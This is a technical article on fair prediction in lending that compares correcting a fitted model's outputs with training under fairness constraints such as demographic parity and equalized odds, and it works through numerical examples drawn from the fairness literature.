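A fairness constraint can force a linear model to predict a constant even when the inputs are normally distributed within every group. Many analysts fit one set of weights for everyone and a separate intercept for each group. Tierny and colleagues show that, with normal inputs, a linear model's unfairness equals the variance across groups of the mean prediction plus the variance across groups of the predictions' standard deviation. Adjusting the intercepts can remove the first term but does not affect the second.

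For example, suppose two equally large groups have one input, x, with mean zero in both groups and a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second, and let m = x. The overall fair optimum multiplies x by 1.5 in the first group and by 0.75 in the second, at a mean squared distance of 0.25 from m. With a single shared weight, the predictions have equal spread only if the weight is zero, and the distance rises to 2.5. Tierny and colleagues describe their aim as finding the best fair predictor among linear models, but their solution uses different weights for different groups whenever the spreads differ, so an analyst who is not allowed to vary the weights by group cannot use it.

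Earlier work on fair linear regression avoided the difficulty with an assumption that rarely holds in real data. Tierny and colleagues point out that Chzhen and Schreuder (2022) assume that the inputs are independent of the group, so only the intercept differs between groups. Parity then requires only replacing the group intercepts with their weighted average.

If the linear model is not allowed to use Z, the weights themselves have to produce parity. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues, 2025) studies two equally large groups whose inputs are normal with the same covariance and means μ and −μ. A linear score with weights θ then has the same spread in both groups, and its unfairness, measured by squared transport distance to the barycenter, is ⟨μ,θ⟩². Parity requires this to be zero, so the weights must be orthogonal to the difference between the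 groups' means.

This condition can produce odd scores. Suppose income and savings each have a standard deviation of 1 within groups and are independent there. Group means are 1 and −1 for income, and 0.5 and −0.5 for savings. The outcome is income plus savings plus noise. The best fair linear score without Z is

−0.2 × income + 0.4 × savings.

Higher income now lowers the score, although it raises the expected outcome. The negative weight on income cancels the group difference that savings introduces. This score's mean squared distance from m is 4.05, hardly better than the 4.25 of a constant score. If the lender may use Z, it can subtract each group's means and keep the original weights, which reduces the distance to 2.25.

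### Predicting with and without the sensitive attribute

Whether a predictor may use Z is also a choice of model class, though a lender may be legally required to choose one option. The functions of X alone are a subset of the functions of X and Z, and the fair optimum within that subset is generally different and less accurate.

In the earlier town example, four fifths of group A live in the north and four fifths of group B in the south, and 90 per cent of northerners and 70 per cent of southerners repay, whatever their group. Knowing someone's group does not improve the predictions, but it helps achieve parity. A rule that uses only the neighbourhood must give north and south the same score, because otherwise more of group A than of group B would get the northern score. Everyone then receives 0.8, at a mean squared distance of 0.010 from m. A rule that also uses Z can assign scores by rank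 within each group, breaking ties at random. It leaves 40 per cent of each group at their original scores of 0.7 or 0.9 and moves the other 60 per cent to 0.8, which reduces the distance to 0.006.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, work out the general solution without Z for two groups. Let η(x) = E(Y|X = x), and define Δ(x) as proportional to

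P(Z = 1|X = x)/p₁ − P(Z = 2|X = x)/p₂.

Δ is positive for inputs more common in group 1, negative for inputs more common in group 2, and zero for inputs equally common in both. Parity holds automatically for the part of the two groups that overlaps, so it holds overall if the surplus of group 1 (the people with Δ > 0, counted by how far they outnumber group 2 members with the same input) has the same distribution of predictions as the surplus of group 2. In the town, group A's surplus is entirely in the north and group B's is entirely in the south, so the scores have to be equal.

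The optimal predictor depends on x only through η(x) and Δ(x). Where Δ is zero, it equals η. Elsewhere it solves a barycenter problem in which the penalty for moving a prediction from η to y is (η − y)²/|Δ|. The penalty is lower where |Δ| is large, because fewer people make up a given amount of surplus there. Unlike f*, this solution has no explicit formula in general, so a developer has to compute it numerically.

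This result undercuts a common reason for leaving Z out, which is to avoid disparate treatment. Divol and Gaucher observe that Δ in effect estimates the missing attribute, so the optimal predictor still involves disparate treatment indirectly. It may also use inputs unrelated to the outcome, simply because they help identify the group.

Divol and Gaucher also prove that if η violates parity, and no value of the inputs reveals the group with certainty, then no fair function of X alone can rank the members of each group as η does. For example, when two applicants from the same group have equal savings, the score with a negative weight on income ranks the one with the higher income lower. They warn that a correction meant to help a protected group may hurt its highly qualified members. The function f*, which uses Z, preserves the order within each group.

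The difficulty disappears in two extreme cases, which *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) describes and calls unrealistic. If X has the same distribution in every group, any function of X satisfies parity. If X determines Z exactly, a function of X can apply a separate rule to each group without being given Z.

Many lenders fall between these two cases because they have an inferred attribute instead of the true one. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* treats the inferred attribute as one more input and recomputes Δ. The optimum then moves from the solution without Z towards the solution with Z as the inference becomes more informative. But an attribute inferred only from inputs the model already has, such as race inferred from surname and address, adds no information, so the solution remains the one without Z and the lender gains no accuracy.

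Post-processing is still possible when Z is unavailable at prediction time. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) gives a general-purpose algorithm that needs no outcomes at the correction stage but requires accurate estimates of both the regression function and the sensitive attribute. The analyst therefore has to choose a model class for predicting the outcome and one for predicting the group, and the corrected scores depend on both.

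## Correcting the best model versus finding the best fair model

Post-processing can use only the information about each person that the fitted model's outputs contain. If the best-fitting model in F relies on the sensitive attribute and leaves out another useful input, the correction removes the effect of the sensitive attribute but cannot recover the omitted input. A fair model in F may use that input, in which case the corrected model can be much less accurate than the best fair model in F.

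### A one-feature example

Let G code two equally large groups as 1 and −1. Let X be another input that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of G, and let the outcome be Y = 1.1G + X. The lender wants a rule that staff can apply by hand, so the model may use only one feature. The model class F therefore contains the linear functions of G alone and the linear functions of X alone.

The best function of G is 1.1G, with a squared loss of 1.00, and the best function of X is X itself, with a loss of 1.21. Training therefore produces 1.1G, which predicts 1.1 for everyone in one group and −1.1 for everyone in the other. The barycenter of these predictions is 0, so the corrected model predicts 0 for everyone and has a loss of 2.21, the entire variance of Y.

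The fair model X is in F and has a loss of 1.21. It is also f*, the best fair model overall. The outcome has no noise, so m = 1.1G + X, and moving both groups to their barycenter removes 1.1G and leaves X. Because F contains f* but not m, searching F for the best fair model finds f*, while fitting a model in F first and correcting it afterwards does not.

The corrected model is also unstable when the coefficient a, which was 1.1 in the example, is close to 1. If a is slightly below 1, the best fit uses X, needs no correction and has a loss of a². If a is slightly above 1, the best fit uses G, and the corrected model has a loss of 1 + a². The loss jumps from about 1 to about 2 with almost no change in the population, while the in-class fair optimum has a loss of a² on both sides. When a is this close to 1, sampling noise determines which feature training picks, so two lenders with equally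 good samples from the same population could end up with a useful fair model and a useless one.

### Equalized odds

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) found the same problem under equalized odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. They studied Hardt and colleagues' correction, which picks the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds and uses only the fitted model's output and Z. The rule may be randomized.

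In their examples Y, Z and X are all 0 or 1, and half the population has Y = 1. Z equals Y with probability 1 − ε and X equals Y with probability 1 − 2ε, independently of each other once Y is known. Take ε = 0.1, so that Z matches the outcome 90 per cent of the time and X matches it 80 per cent of the time. Predicting with X alone satisfies equalized odds, because it approves 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters in both groups. (It violates parity, since it approves 74 per cent of one group and 26 per cent of the other.)

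In Example 1, F contains every function and training minimises 0-1 loss, the share of people who get the wrong label. When X and Z disagree, Z is right 69 per cent of the time, so the best classifier always follows Z and has an error of 0.1. Because its label is identical to Z, a correction that uses just the label and Z can only set an approval rate for each group. Equalized odds requires these rates to be equal, which gives an error of 0.5. The fair classifier that follows X has an error of 0.2.

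Example 2 uses squared loss and sparse linear functions with at most one feature. The best fit is 0.8Z + 0.1, which again depends only on Z. The corrected model predicts 0.5 for everyone, with a loss of 0.25, while the fair model 0.6X + 0.2 has a loss of 0.16.

The table shows these results and two variants from the same paper. One uses the loss that support vector machines minimise, hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − Yf) with outcomes Y coded as 1 and −1. The other limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as lasso regression does.

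| Training loss | Model class | Best fit, using Z | Fair model using X | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | All functions | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Hinge | All functions | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Squared | Linear, one feature | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Squared | Linear, weights sum to at most 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The last row needs a small repair. The limit on the weights is 1/2 − 2ε, and for ε between 0.08 and 0.25 the best fit puts all of it on Z. Woodworth and colleagues state that the fair model has a loss of at most 1/16 + 3ε/2 + 3ε². That bound is below the constant's loss of 1/4 only when ε is less than about 0.104, so it does not establish the result for most of the range. But the last term should be negative. The fair model in their appendix is (1/2 − 2ε)X + 1/4 + ε. It misses by 1/4 + ε when X matches Y and by 3/4 − ε otherwise, so its loss is

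(1 − 2ε)(1/4 + ε)² + 2ε(3/4 − ε)² = 1/16 + 3ε/2 − 3ε².

This is less than 1/4 by 3(1/4 − ε)², so the fair model beats the corrected one for every ε in the range.

### What the training loss keeps

The failure in Example 1 comes from the loss rather than from a restricted class, since F contains every function. The most accurate label is the same whether an applicant has a 69 per cent or a 97 per cent chance of repaying, so minimising 0-1 loss does not require a model to distinguish the two.

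Squared loss does distinguish them. With every function allowed, it leads to the conditional expectation m, which takes four values here:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Z = 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A cut-off of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second approves exactly the people with X = 1. The corrected classifier has an error of 0.2, the lowest possible under equalized odds in this population. Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting m in this way always gives the best equalized-odds classifier. A lender that plans to correct a model afterwards should therefore keep the model's scores as well as its approve-or-reject decisions.

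Keeping the scores does not help in Example 2, because a one-feature score has only two values, one for each group. The model class and the loss are separate causes, so fixing only one may not be enough.

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, express the lost information as an extra constraint. They prove that correcting a classifier's labels is equivalent to training a fair classifier under the constraint that, among people in the same group with the same initial label, those with Y = 1 and those with Y = 0 have the same chance of a positive final decision. In Example 1, everyone in a group has the same initial label, so the constraint rules out predicting with X, which approves 80 per cent of each group's repayers and 20 per cent of its defaulters.

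They conclude that training under equalized odds always does at least as well as correcting labels, but this requires F to be large enough to contain the corrected classifier. With a smaller class, the corrected model can lie outside F and outperform the model trained under equalized odds, as in the earlier parity example with uniform inputs in one group and normal inputs in the other. So neither approach is always better when F is restricted.

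### Putting the constraint into training

One remedy is to add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, penalise the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. They drew 5,000 points from the distribution in Example 1 with ε = 0.1 and fitted a logistic regression on both features. Without the penalty the decisions followed Z, and with a large enough penalty they followed X. They contrast this with the error of 0.5 from post-processing, but that figure assumes only the predicted labels are available. Logistic regression also produces scores, and in this example separate cut-offs on the unpenalised scores would recover X just as well. The penalty would have an advantage in a one-feature class, where the unpenalised scores would not depend on X.

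Woodworth and colleagues propose a two-step procedure with a statistical guarantee. The analyst splits the data in half. On the first half, the analyst finds the classifier in F with the fewest errors among those whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by no more than a small tolerance. The tolerance has to be positive. For instance, if one group has two repayers in the sample and the other has three, the repayers' approval rates can match only at 0 or 1. On the second half, the analyst applies the usual post-processing correction to this nearly fair classifier.

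The correction now adds little error, because removing a difference of at most α between the groups' rates raises the error by at most α. In Example 1 the rates differed by 1, the largest possible amount, so this bound did not limit the increase.

The second step is there because a flexible class can overfit the fairness constraint just as it can overfit the outcomes. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier from the first step looks fair on the training data but has a true disparity that grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in F. The correction chooses only four numbers, an approval probability for each combination of label and group, so it has little room to overfit. To come within η of the best fair classifier's error and keep the disparity below α, the procedure needs a number of records proportional to

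(V/η² + 1/α²)/p,

where V is the VC dimension of F, a standard measure of a class's flexibility, and p is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. V affects the accuracy term but not the fairness term. If defaulters from the smaller group make up 1 per cent of applicants, the lender needs 25 times as many records as it would if all four combinations were equally common.

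### Computational hardness and a relaxation

The first step requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors, which is intractable for almost any interesting class. The usual workaround of using linear scores and a convex loss fails here. If equalized odds must hold at every cut-off, the only fair linear score may be a constant. Woodworth and colleagues therefore require only that the sign of the score satisfy equalized odds, and prove that even this problem is hard. In the worst case, finding a predictor with disparity below 1/8 and hinge loss within 1/8 of the best fair linear predictor's takes exponential time, assuming a conjecture about the difficulty of refuting random logical formulas of a type called K-XOR.

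The proof takes a prediction problem that is hard under this conjecture and uses its data for one group. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a predictor can satisfy equalized odds and have a low loss only if it predicts well in the first group. Anyone who could find such a predictor quickly could therefore solve the original problem quickly.

Their way out is a weaker condition called equalized correlations, which involves only variances and covariances. It requires

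corr(prediction, Z) = corr(prediction, Y) × corr(Y, Z),

so the prediction may be correlated with Z only as much as their shared relationship with Y implies. For a linear score this is a single linear equation in the weights, and standard convex optimisation can handle it. If all the variables are jointly normal, a linear score that meets this condition also satisfies equalized odds. Otherwise the condition is generally weaker, and a lender that relies on it may still have unequal error rates.

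Under this condition and squared loss, correcting the best linear fit does as well as finding the best fair linear model, provided the class allows every linear function of X and Z. With ε = 0.1, the least-squares fit on both features is roughly 0.28X + 0.67Z + 0.03. Multiplying it by about 2.14 and subtracting about 1.42Z leaves 0.6X plus a constant, which is the fair model with a loss of 0.16. The correction can cancel the Z term because it has access to each person's group. The one-feature fit in Example 2 does not use X, so correcting it still cannot produce this fair model, even under the relaxed condition.

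### Fair learning as repeated ordinary learning

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) develops the exponentiated gradient method mentioned earlier, which handles both parity and equalized odds. The paper contrasts this method with post-processing, which "is not guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier".

The method treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses classifiers to minimise total cost, and the other sets a multiplier λ for each group that acts as a price on unfairness. Under parity, rejecting a person costs 1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise. Approving a person in group z costs 1 if they would have defaulted and 0 otherwise, plus

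λ_z/p_z − Σλ,

where p_z is the group's share of the population and the sum covers all groups. Suppose two groups are equally large and the current classifiers approve group A too often. If the second player sets λ to 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, approving anyone in A costs an extra 0.2 and approving anyone in B costs 0.2 less. The first player refits the classifier with these costs, the second player updates the multipliers, and the process repeats until neither can gain much by changing course.

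The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. Its error is close to that of the best fair mixture of classifiers in F. Training requires Z, but prediction requires it only if Z is one of the model's inputs. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on four data sets, post-processing removed almost all the disparity but sometimes made more errors than their method at a similar level of disparity.

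This does not contradict the hardness result, because the method assumes that someone can solve the weighted classification problem in F. For many classes that problem is also hard, so developers use approximate algorithms, and the guarantee is only as good as the approximation.

*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extends the approach to scores. Parity for a score means equal approval rates at every possible cut-off, which is an infinite number of constraints. The method rounds predictions down to a grid and enforces the constraint only at the grid points, which changes the loss by no more than the grid spacing. The direct version expands each record into one record per grid point. Two faster versions use ordinary regression algorithms without adding records, but they are heuristics.

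Allowing mixtures can improve the optimum considerably. In the example with uniform and normal inputs, the best fair pair of lines had a mean squared distance of 0.083 from m. Suppose the lender leaves the normal group's predictions unchanged and draws a random slope for each applicant in the uniform group. If the slope is the length of a three-dimensional standard normal vector divided by √3, the uniform group's predictions have exactly the same normal distribution as the other group's, and the mean squared distance from m falls to about 0.0066. But two applicants from the uniform group with identical records can now get different scores. Tang and Zhang warn that such randomness may be unacceptable in high-stakes decisions.

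### A separate optimum for each class

Training under a fairness constraint avoids the failure in the one-feature example, but the solution then depends on the model class F. The multipliers also depend on F, since they reflect the disparities that classifiers in F produce. A lender that moves from logistic regression to decision trees cannot reuse its old model or its old multipliers.

Descriptions of these methods can obscure their dependence on the model class. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for methods that reduce bias, labels a simpler variant of the reductions approach "Model Independent" because it works with any learner that produces 0-1 predictions. The variant still has to repeat its search for each model class.

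The search also takes a lot of computation. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) states that the reductions approach needs roughly (log k)/ν² model fits for k groups and an accuracy of ν, and that a developer who changes the constraint or its tolerance cannot reuse them. Halving ν quadruples the number of fits. A lender comparing four model classes at five tolerances would have to run the search 20 times. All of these training methods also use Z, so American lenders that keep demographic data from their model builders would have to give it to them.

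Globus-Harris and colleagues train one score that a lender can later correct for many different constraints. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues independently take the same approach in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2022). The score must be multicalibrated with respect to F, which roughly means that among people with the same score, the score is right on average, including within any subset that a function in F picks out.

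The one-feature fit in Example 2 fails this test. It predicts 0.9 for everyone with Z = 1, but only 69 per cent of those who also have X = 0 repay, and a function of X in F identifies them. To pass, the score must use X as well as Z, even though no member of F uses both. After correction, a score that passes can approximately match the best fair model in F under any of the constraints it was trained to support. The lender must still choose F before training the score, because F determines which subsets the test covers.

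## When correcting outputs loses little

In the one-feature examples, post-processing failed worst when the fitted model was far from m, the conditional expectation E(Y|X,Z). A lender with many records and a flexible model can get much closer to m. The lender's corrected predictions are then nearly as accurate as the best fair predictions, and switching to another model class that also fits well barely changes their accuracy.

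### A bound from two triangle inequalities

Let ‖f − h‖ denote the root-mean-square difference between two predictors. Suppose the fitted model f′ is at a distance ε from m, and let V be the distance from m to the overall fair optimum f*, as before. Under squared loss and parity, the corrected model g satisfies

V ≤ ‖m − g‖ ≤ V + 2ε.

The lower limit holds because g is fair and no fair function is closer to m than f*. For the upper limit, recall that g is the fair function closest to f′. Since f* is also fair, g is at least as close to f′ as f* is, so

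‖f′ − g‖ ≤ ‖f′ − f*‖ ≤ ‖f′ − m‖ + ‖m − f*‖ = ε + V.

Going from m to g through f′ adds another ε. The argument works for any other fairness condition, as long as g is the closest function to f′ and f* is the closest function to m in the same set of fair functions.

The table checks the bound on three earlier examples. The first two rows use the two-group example, where X is uniform and the outcome is X in group 0 and X² in group 1. In the third row, Y = 1.1G + X and the model may use only one feature.

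| Fitted model | V | ε | V + 2ε | Actual distance of g from m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line per group | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0.197 | 0.099 |
| Group averages | 0.091 | 0.293 | 0.678 | 0.305 |
| 1.1G | 1.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.487 |

When each group has its own line, the corrected model is only 8 per cent further from m than the best fair predictor is. In the other two rows, the corrected model is a constant, and the bound is too loose to be informative.

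The bound also limits what a lender can gain by searching F for a fair model instead. Every fair model is at least V from m, so the search can reduce the distance by at most 2ε. If ε is small, the extra computation is probably not worth it.

The lender can't calculate ε directly because it depends on m, which the lender doesn't know. By the orthogonal decomposition, the squared loss of f′ exceeds that of m by ε². If another model's squared loss is 0.01 lower than that of f′ on a large set of new records, then ε must be at least about 0.1. But failing to find a better model does not prove that ε is small, so it is easier for a lender to discover that its model class is causing harm than to rule this out.

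A small ε also guarantees only average accuracy, and individual predictions can still change a great deal. Suppose X is uniform in two equally large groups. In group 1, m = x. In group 0, m barely varies, rising from 0.495 to 0.505 as x goes from 0 to 1. A fitted model that is right about group 1 but reverses the slope in group 0 has an ε of only 0.004. To achieve parity, the correction has to stretch group 0's narrow range of predictions until their distribution matches the barycenter. A member of group 0 with x = 0.9 receives 0.70 from the overall fair optimum and 0.30 from the corrected model. The two predictors are almost equally accurate, at distances of 0.143 and 0.146 from m, but they rank the members of group 0 in opposite orders.

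### Why the true scores are enough for yes-or-no outcomes

Hardt and colleagues prove a more general optimality result for binary outcomes. Their Proposition 5.2 covers any loss function and any "oblivious" fairness condition, meaning one that depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the group and the outcome, as parity and equalized odds do. For every such condition, there is a best fair predictor that uses only m and Z, possibly with randomness.

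The proof shows that any other information a rule uses can be replaced by a random choice. Suppose 1,000 applicants in one group each have a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and a fair rule approves the 300 of them who own a home. Home ownership doesn't help predict repayment among these applicants, since they all have the same chance. The lender could instead approve each of the 1,000 with probability 0.3. Either way, it approves on average 180 people who repay and 120 who default. Making the same replacement at every value of m in each group doesn't change the rule's expected loss or its fairness.

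This works because a single probability fully describes the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome. When the outcome is a dollar amount, two borrowers can have the same average but different distributions. One might be certain to cost the lender $500, while the other has an even chance of costing $1,000 or nothing. A lender that particularly wants to avoid losses above $800 must tell them apart.

The proposition requires no model class, but it does require m. Hardt and colleagues therefore add a bound for imperfect scores under equalized odds. Among people in one group with the same outcome, the share who score above a given cut-off may differ between the fitted score and m. The largest such difference, over all groups, outcomes and cut-offs, is the conditional Kolmogorov distance d. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the corrected classifier's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most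 2√2 × d. A distance of 0.01 therefore adds at most about 2.8 percentage points of error.

In the one-feature example of Woodworth and colleagues, where the fitted score depends only on the group, d is 0.8. The bound then allows the error rate to increase by more than 2. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound does not rule out their counterexample.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The correction chooses its cut-offs using actual outcomes, so only the fitted score's ranking of people within each group affects the result. If that ranking is exactly the same as m's, the correction produces the best fair classifier, even when every score is half what it should be.

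### Fair classifiers as cut-offs on the true scores

A later paper, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024), gives the best cut-offs explicitly. It treats fair classification like the design of a statistical test. A good fair classifier makes as few errors as possible for a given amount of disparity, just as a good test detects as many real effects as possible for a given rate of false alarms.

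For parity with two groups, this leads to a simple trade. Approving someone whose probability of repayment is m, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2m. It also raises their group's approval rate, and by more if the group is small. Suppose that group 0 would have the higher approval rate without a constraint. The best classifier then approves people whose m exceeds

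1/2 + t/(2p₀) in group 0 and 1/2 − t/(2p₁) in group 1,

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. The lender raises t from zero until the disparity falls to the permitted level, which takes a search over a single number.

In the two-group example, x and x² can be read as probabilities of repayment. Without a fairness constraint, a cut-off of 0.5 approves 50 per cent of group 0 and 29 per cent of group 1, with an error rate of 22.3 per cent. Parity requires t = 0.118, which makes the cut-offs 0.618 and 0.382 for groups 0 and 1. The lender then approves 38.2 per cent of each group, with an error rate of 23.5 per cent.

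If the lender uses the fitted lines in place of m, the same procedure approves 41.7 per cent of each group, with an error rate of 23.6 per cent. Switching to the lines changes how many people get a loan but adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate. With group averages, the procedure rejects everyone and the error rate is 41.7 per cent.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends this form to more than two outcomes, to overlapping groups and to lenders that cannot observe Z when deciding. For each person, the classifier takes the expected loss of each possible decision, adds a fairness term that depends on the groups the person probably belongs to, and picks the decision with the lowest total.

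They also bound the loss added by imperfect estimates. If the absolute errors in the fitted losses, summed over the possible decisions, average ε₁, the corrected classifier's expected loss is at most ε₁ above the optimum. For the fitted lines, the bound is 6.4 percentage points of extra error, about 50 times the actual increase.

Errors in predicting the group can raise the error rate much more. If the group predictor has a normalised error of ε_g and the lender tolerates a disparity of α, the error rate may rise by up to 2ε_g/(α + ε_g). With ε_g = 0.01, this upper bound is 18 percentage points at a tolerance of 0.1 and 100 points at a tolerance of 0.01. The case that correction does little harm is therefore strongest when the lender knows each applicant's group or accepts some disparity.

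Xian and Zhao consider near-optimal scores "not out of reach" now that developers can train large models. That seems reasonable for a lender free to use such models, but computing the scores still requires choosing a model class. For example, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes FairBayes, a method that applies the cut-off formula to scores from a parametric model, fitted separately to each group.

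*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) identifies three sources of error in this kind of post-processing. The errors from the limited sample and from estimating group frequencies shrink as the lender collects data. The third error is the gap between the fitted model and the true conditional distribution, part of which remains if the model class is too small.

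### The best possible learning rate

Fukuchi's theorem, mentioned earlier, is perhaps the strongest argument for fitting an ordinary model first and correcting it afterwards. It shows that, under certain assumptions, this approach learns the overall fair optimum as fast as any method can.

The analyst begins with a set 𝒫 of populations the data might come from, such as all those in which the outcome varies smoothly with the inputs. A method's worst-case error is its expected squared distance from f* in the population in 𝒫 where that distance is largest. The comparison includes every method that achieves parity as the sample size goes to infinity, so the theorem does not guarantee exact parity for any finite sample.

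Let R(n) be the smallest worst-case error that ordinary regression can achieve in one group with n records, and let R_fair(n) be the corresponding error for fair regression with n records in total. If the records come from the groups in proportion to their size, Theorem 2 gives

R(n) ≤ R_fair(n) ≤ C [L² Σ p_z R(n_z) + (n / ln n)^(−a/(a+b))],

where n_z is the number of records from group z and C is a constant. The number L limits how much the maps to the barycenter can stretch or compress differences between predictions. The last term is the error from estimating those maps. It falls faster when simple functions approximate the maps well (large a) and when the families of approximating functions grow slowly (small b).

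The lower limit comes from the case where all groups are identical. Parity then adds no error, so f* equals m, and a method that finds f* also solves ordinary regression. Fair regression therefore cannot be easier than ordinary regression in the worst case.

The upper limit comes from an algorithm that first fits the best available ordinary regression to half the records in each group. It then runs the other half through the fitted model and uses those predictions, without the outcomes, to estimate the maps to the barycenter. Finally, it applies the maps to the fitted model.

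When there are many inputs, ordinary regression is usually harder than estimating the maps, because the maps act on a single number. Suppose the outcome depends on four inputs through a function with two derivatives, and the maps are equally smooth. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regression error falls as n^(−1/2) and the map error as n^(−4/5). With 10,000 records, these are about 0.01 and 0.0006. (The paper's formula omits a factor of 2 that appears in the regression exponent in the standard result for squared error.) A bound that Chzhen and colleagues proved in 2020 could never fall faster than n^(−1/2), however smooth the problem was.

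The theorem makes two sets of assumptions. The first limits what the analyst can know about the groups in advance. Any possible outcome distribution can occur with any possible input distribution, and swapping the groups in a population in 𝒫 gives another population in 𝒫. The average of two possible regression functions must also be possible.

The second set concerns the predictions of m. Their distribution in each group must satisfy a Poincaré-type inequality, which excludes distributions that split into separate clusters. The maps to the barycenter must also stretch or compress differences by at most a factor of L.

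This last assumption is restrictive enough to exclude even the two-group example, because near zero the map for group 1 stretches differences without limit. In the example where group 0's predictions range only from 0.495 to 0.505, L must be at least 50, so L² is at least 2,500. Fukuchi's theorem needs a limit on this stretching because it bounds the distance from f*, and small errors in m can move the corrected predictions far from f*. The V + 2ε bound applies only to the distance from m, so it doesn't need the limit.

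No model class appears in the theorem, but the choice of 𝒫 plays a similar role. If 𝒫 contains only populations in which m is linear, an optimal regression method for 𝒫 may search only linear functions. The guarantee then doesn't cover a population where the outcome is X², since that population is outside 𝒫. A larger 𝒫 extends the guarantee to more populations, but R(n) falls more slowly.

### Multicalibrated scores

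Post-processing can also work well when the score is far from m, if the lender only wants to match the best fair model in a chosen class. The score then needs to be multicalibrated, which is a stronger form of calibration.

A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of v, a share v repay. This is a weak requirement, since giving everyone the overall repayment rate satisfies it. Multiaccuracy instead requires the average score to equal the repayment rate within every subset in some collection. Multicalibration combines the two by requiring the score to be calibrated within every subset. In symbols, for every score v and every function c that picks out a subset in the collection,

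E[c(X,Z)(Y − v) | score = v] = 0.

In practice the lender allows a small total error, α, measured as the sum of the absolute violations at each score, weighted by how often that score occurs.

A standard way to learn such a score is to correct one mistake at a time. The lender looks within one of the subsets for people who share a score that differs from their repayment rate, and replaces their score with that rate. If these people are a share q of the population and their score moves by δ, the squared error falls by qδ². The error cannot fall below zero, so the process stops after a limited number of sizeable corrections.

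The one-feature score in Woodworth and colleagues' example is not multicalibrated, because it gives 0.9 to everyone with Z = 1, whatever their X. The process lowers that score to 0.69 for those with X = 0, raises it to 0.97 for those with X = 1, and makes the matching changes where Z = 0. These four corrections turn the score into m and reduce the squared loss from 0.09 to 0.075.

But a multicalibrated score need not equal m. Suppose two inputs are independent coin flips, and people repay 90 per cent of the time when the flips match and 10 per cent of the time when they don't. If each subset depends on only one flip, a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated, since half of the people in each subset repay. Decisions based on this score have an error rate of 50 per cent. No rule that uses only one flip does better, but a rule that uses both is wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

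### One score for many constraints

For their reusable score to do about as well as the best fair classifier in F, Globus-Harris and colleagues require the collection to include the fairness groups, the set of people each classifier in F approves, and the overlaps between the two. If the groups overlap, the score must also be accurate on certain sets defined by cut-offs.

We can see why this works by comparing the real population with a simulated one, made up of the same people, in which each person repays with probability equal to their score. The error rate of the best fair classifier in F depends on how many repayers it rejects and how many defaulters it approves. Multicalibration makes both numbers nearly the same in the two populations, so this classifier is about as accurate and as fair in the simulation as in reality.

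The correction finds the best fair rule in the simulation, where the score is the true conditional expectation, so the rule does at least as well there as any fair member of F. The rule uses only the score and the person's groups, so calibration within those groups ensures it performs almost as well in reality.

The correction needs no new outcomes because it uses the score in their place. Ten overlapping groups can divide the population into as many as 1,024 combinations, but the lender only has to find ten numbers, which together determine the cut-off for every combination.

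The guarantee is weak for small groups because the permitted disparity is divided by the group's share of the population. Suppose the constraint applies to false positive rates (the share of defaulters the lender approves) with a tolerance of 0.01. If a group's defaulters make up 2 per cent of the population, their approval rate may differ from that of all defaulters by up to 50 percentage points.

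Hu and colleagues cover other losses and constraints. Under squared loss, a lender that wants only equal average predictions can use a score that is calibrated within each group and accurate on average for each function in F. Parity for scores requires the groups' whole distributions of predictions to match. For that, the score must also be accurate among the people in each group to whom a function in F gives the same prediction. This theorem applies only when the set of possible predictions is finite, and the corrected rule may be random.

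Calibration within each group is enough for a narrower purpose. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies sufficiency, which requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, and that rejected applicants would also repay at the same rate in every group. It derives the best decisions under this condition from scores calibrated within each group, without using the original inputs or further outcomes. The scores limit how good these decisions can be, and for some sets of groups no rule satisfies sufficiency exactly.

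### The price of a reusable score

For a multicalibration error of α, Globus-Harris and colleagues guarantee that the corrected classifier's error rate is at most 5α + 4√α above that of the best fair classifier in F. For this bound to be 5 percentage points or less, α must be at most about 0.00015.

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) proves that about α⁻³ records are enough to learn such a score, up to constant and logarithmic factors, which matches the known worst-case lower bound. Taken literally, this bound means the lender would need almost 300 billion records. Real populations are unlikely to be this difficult, so the case for using multicalibrated scores in practice has to rest mainly on measured performance.

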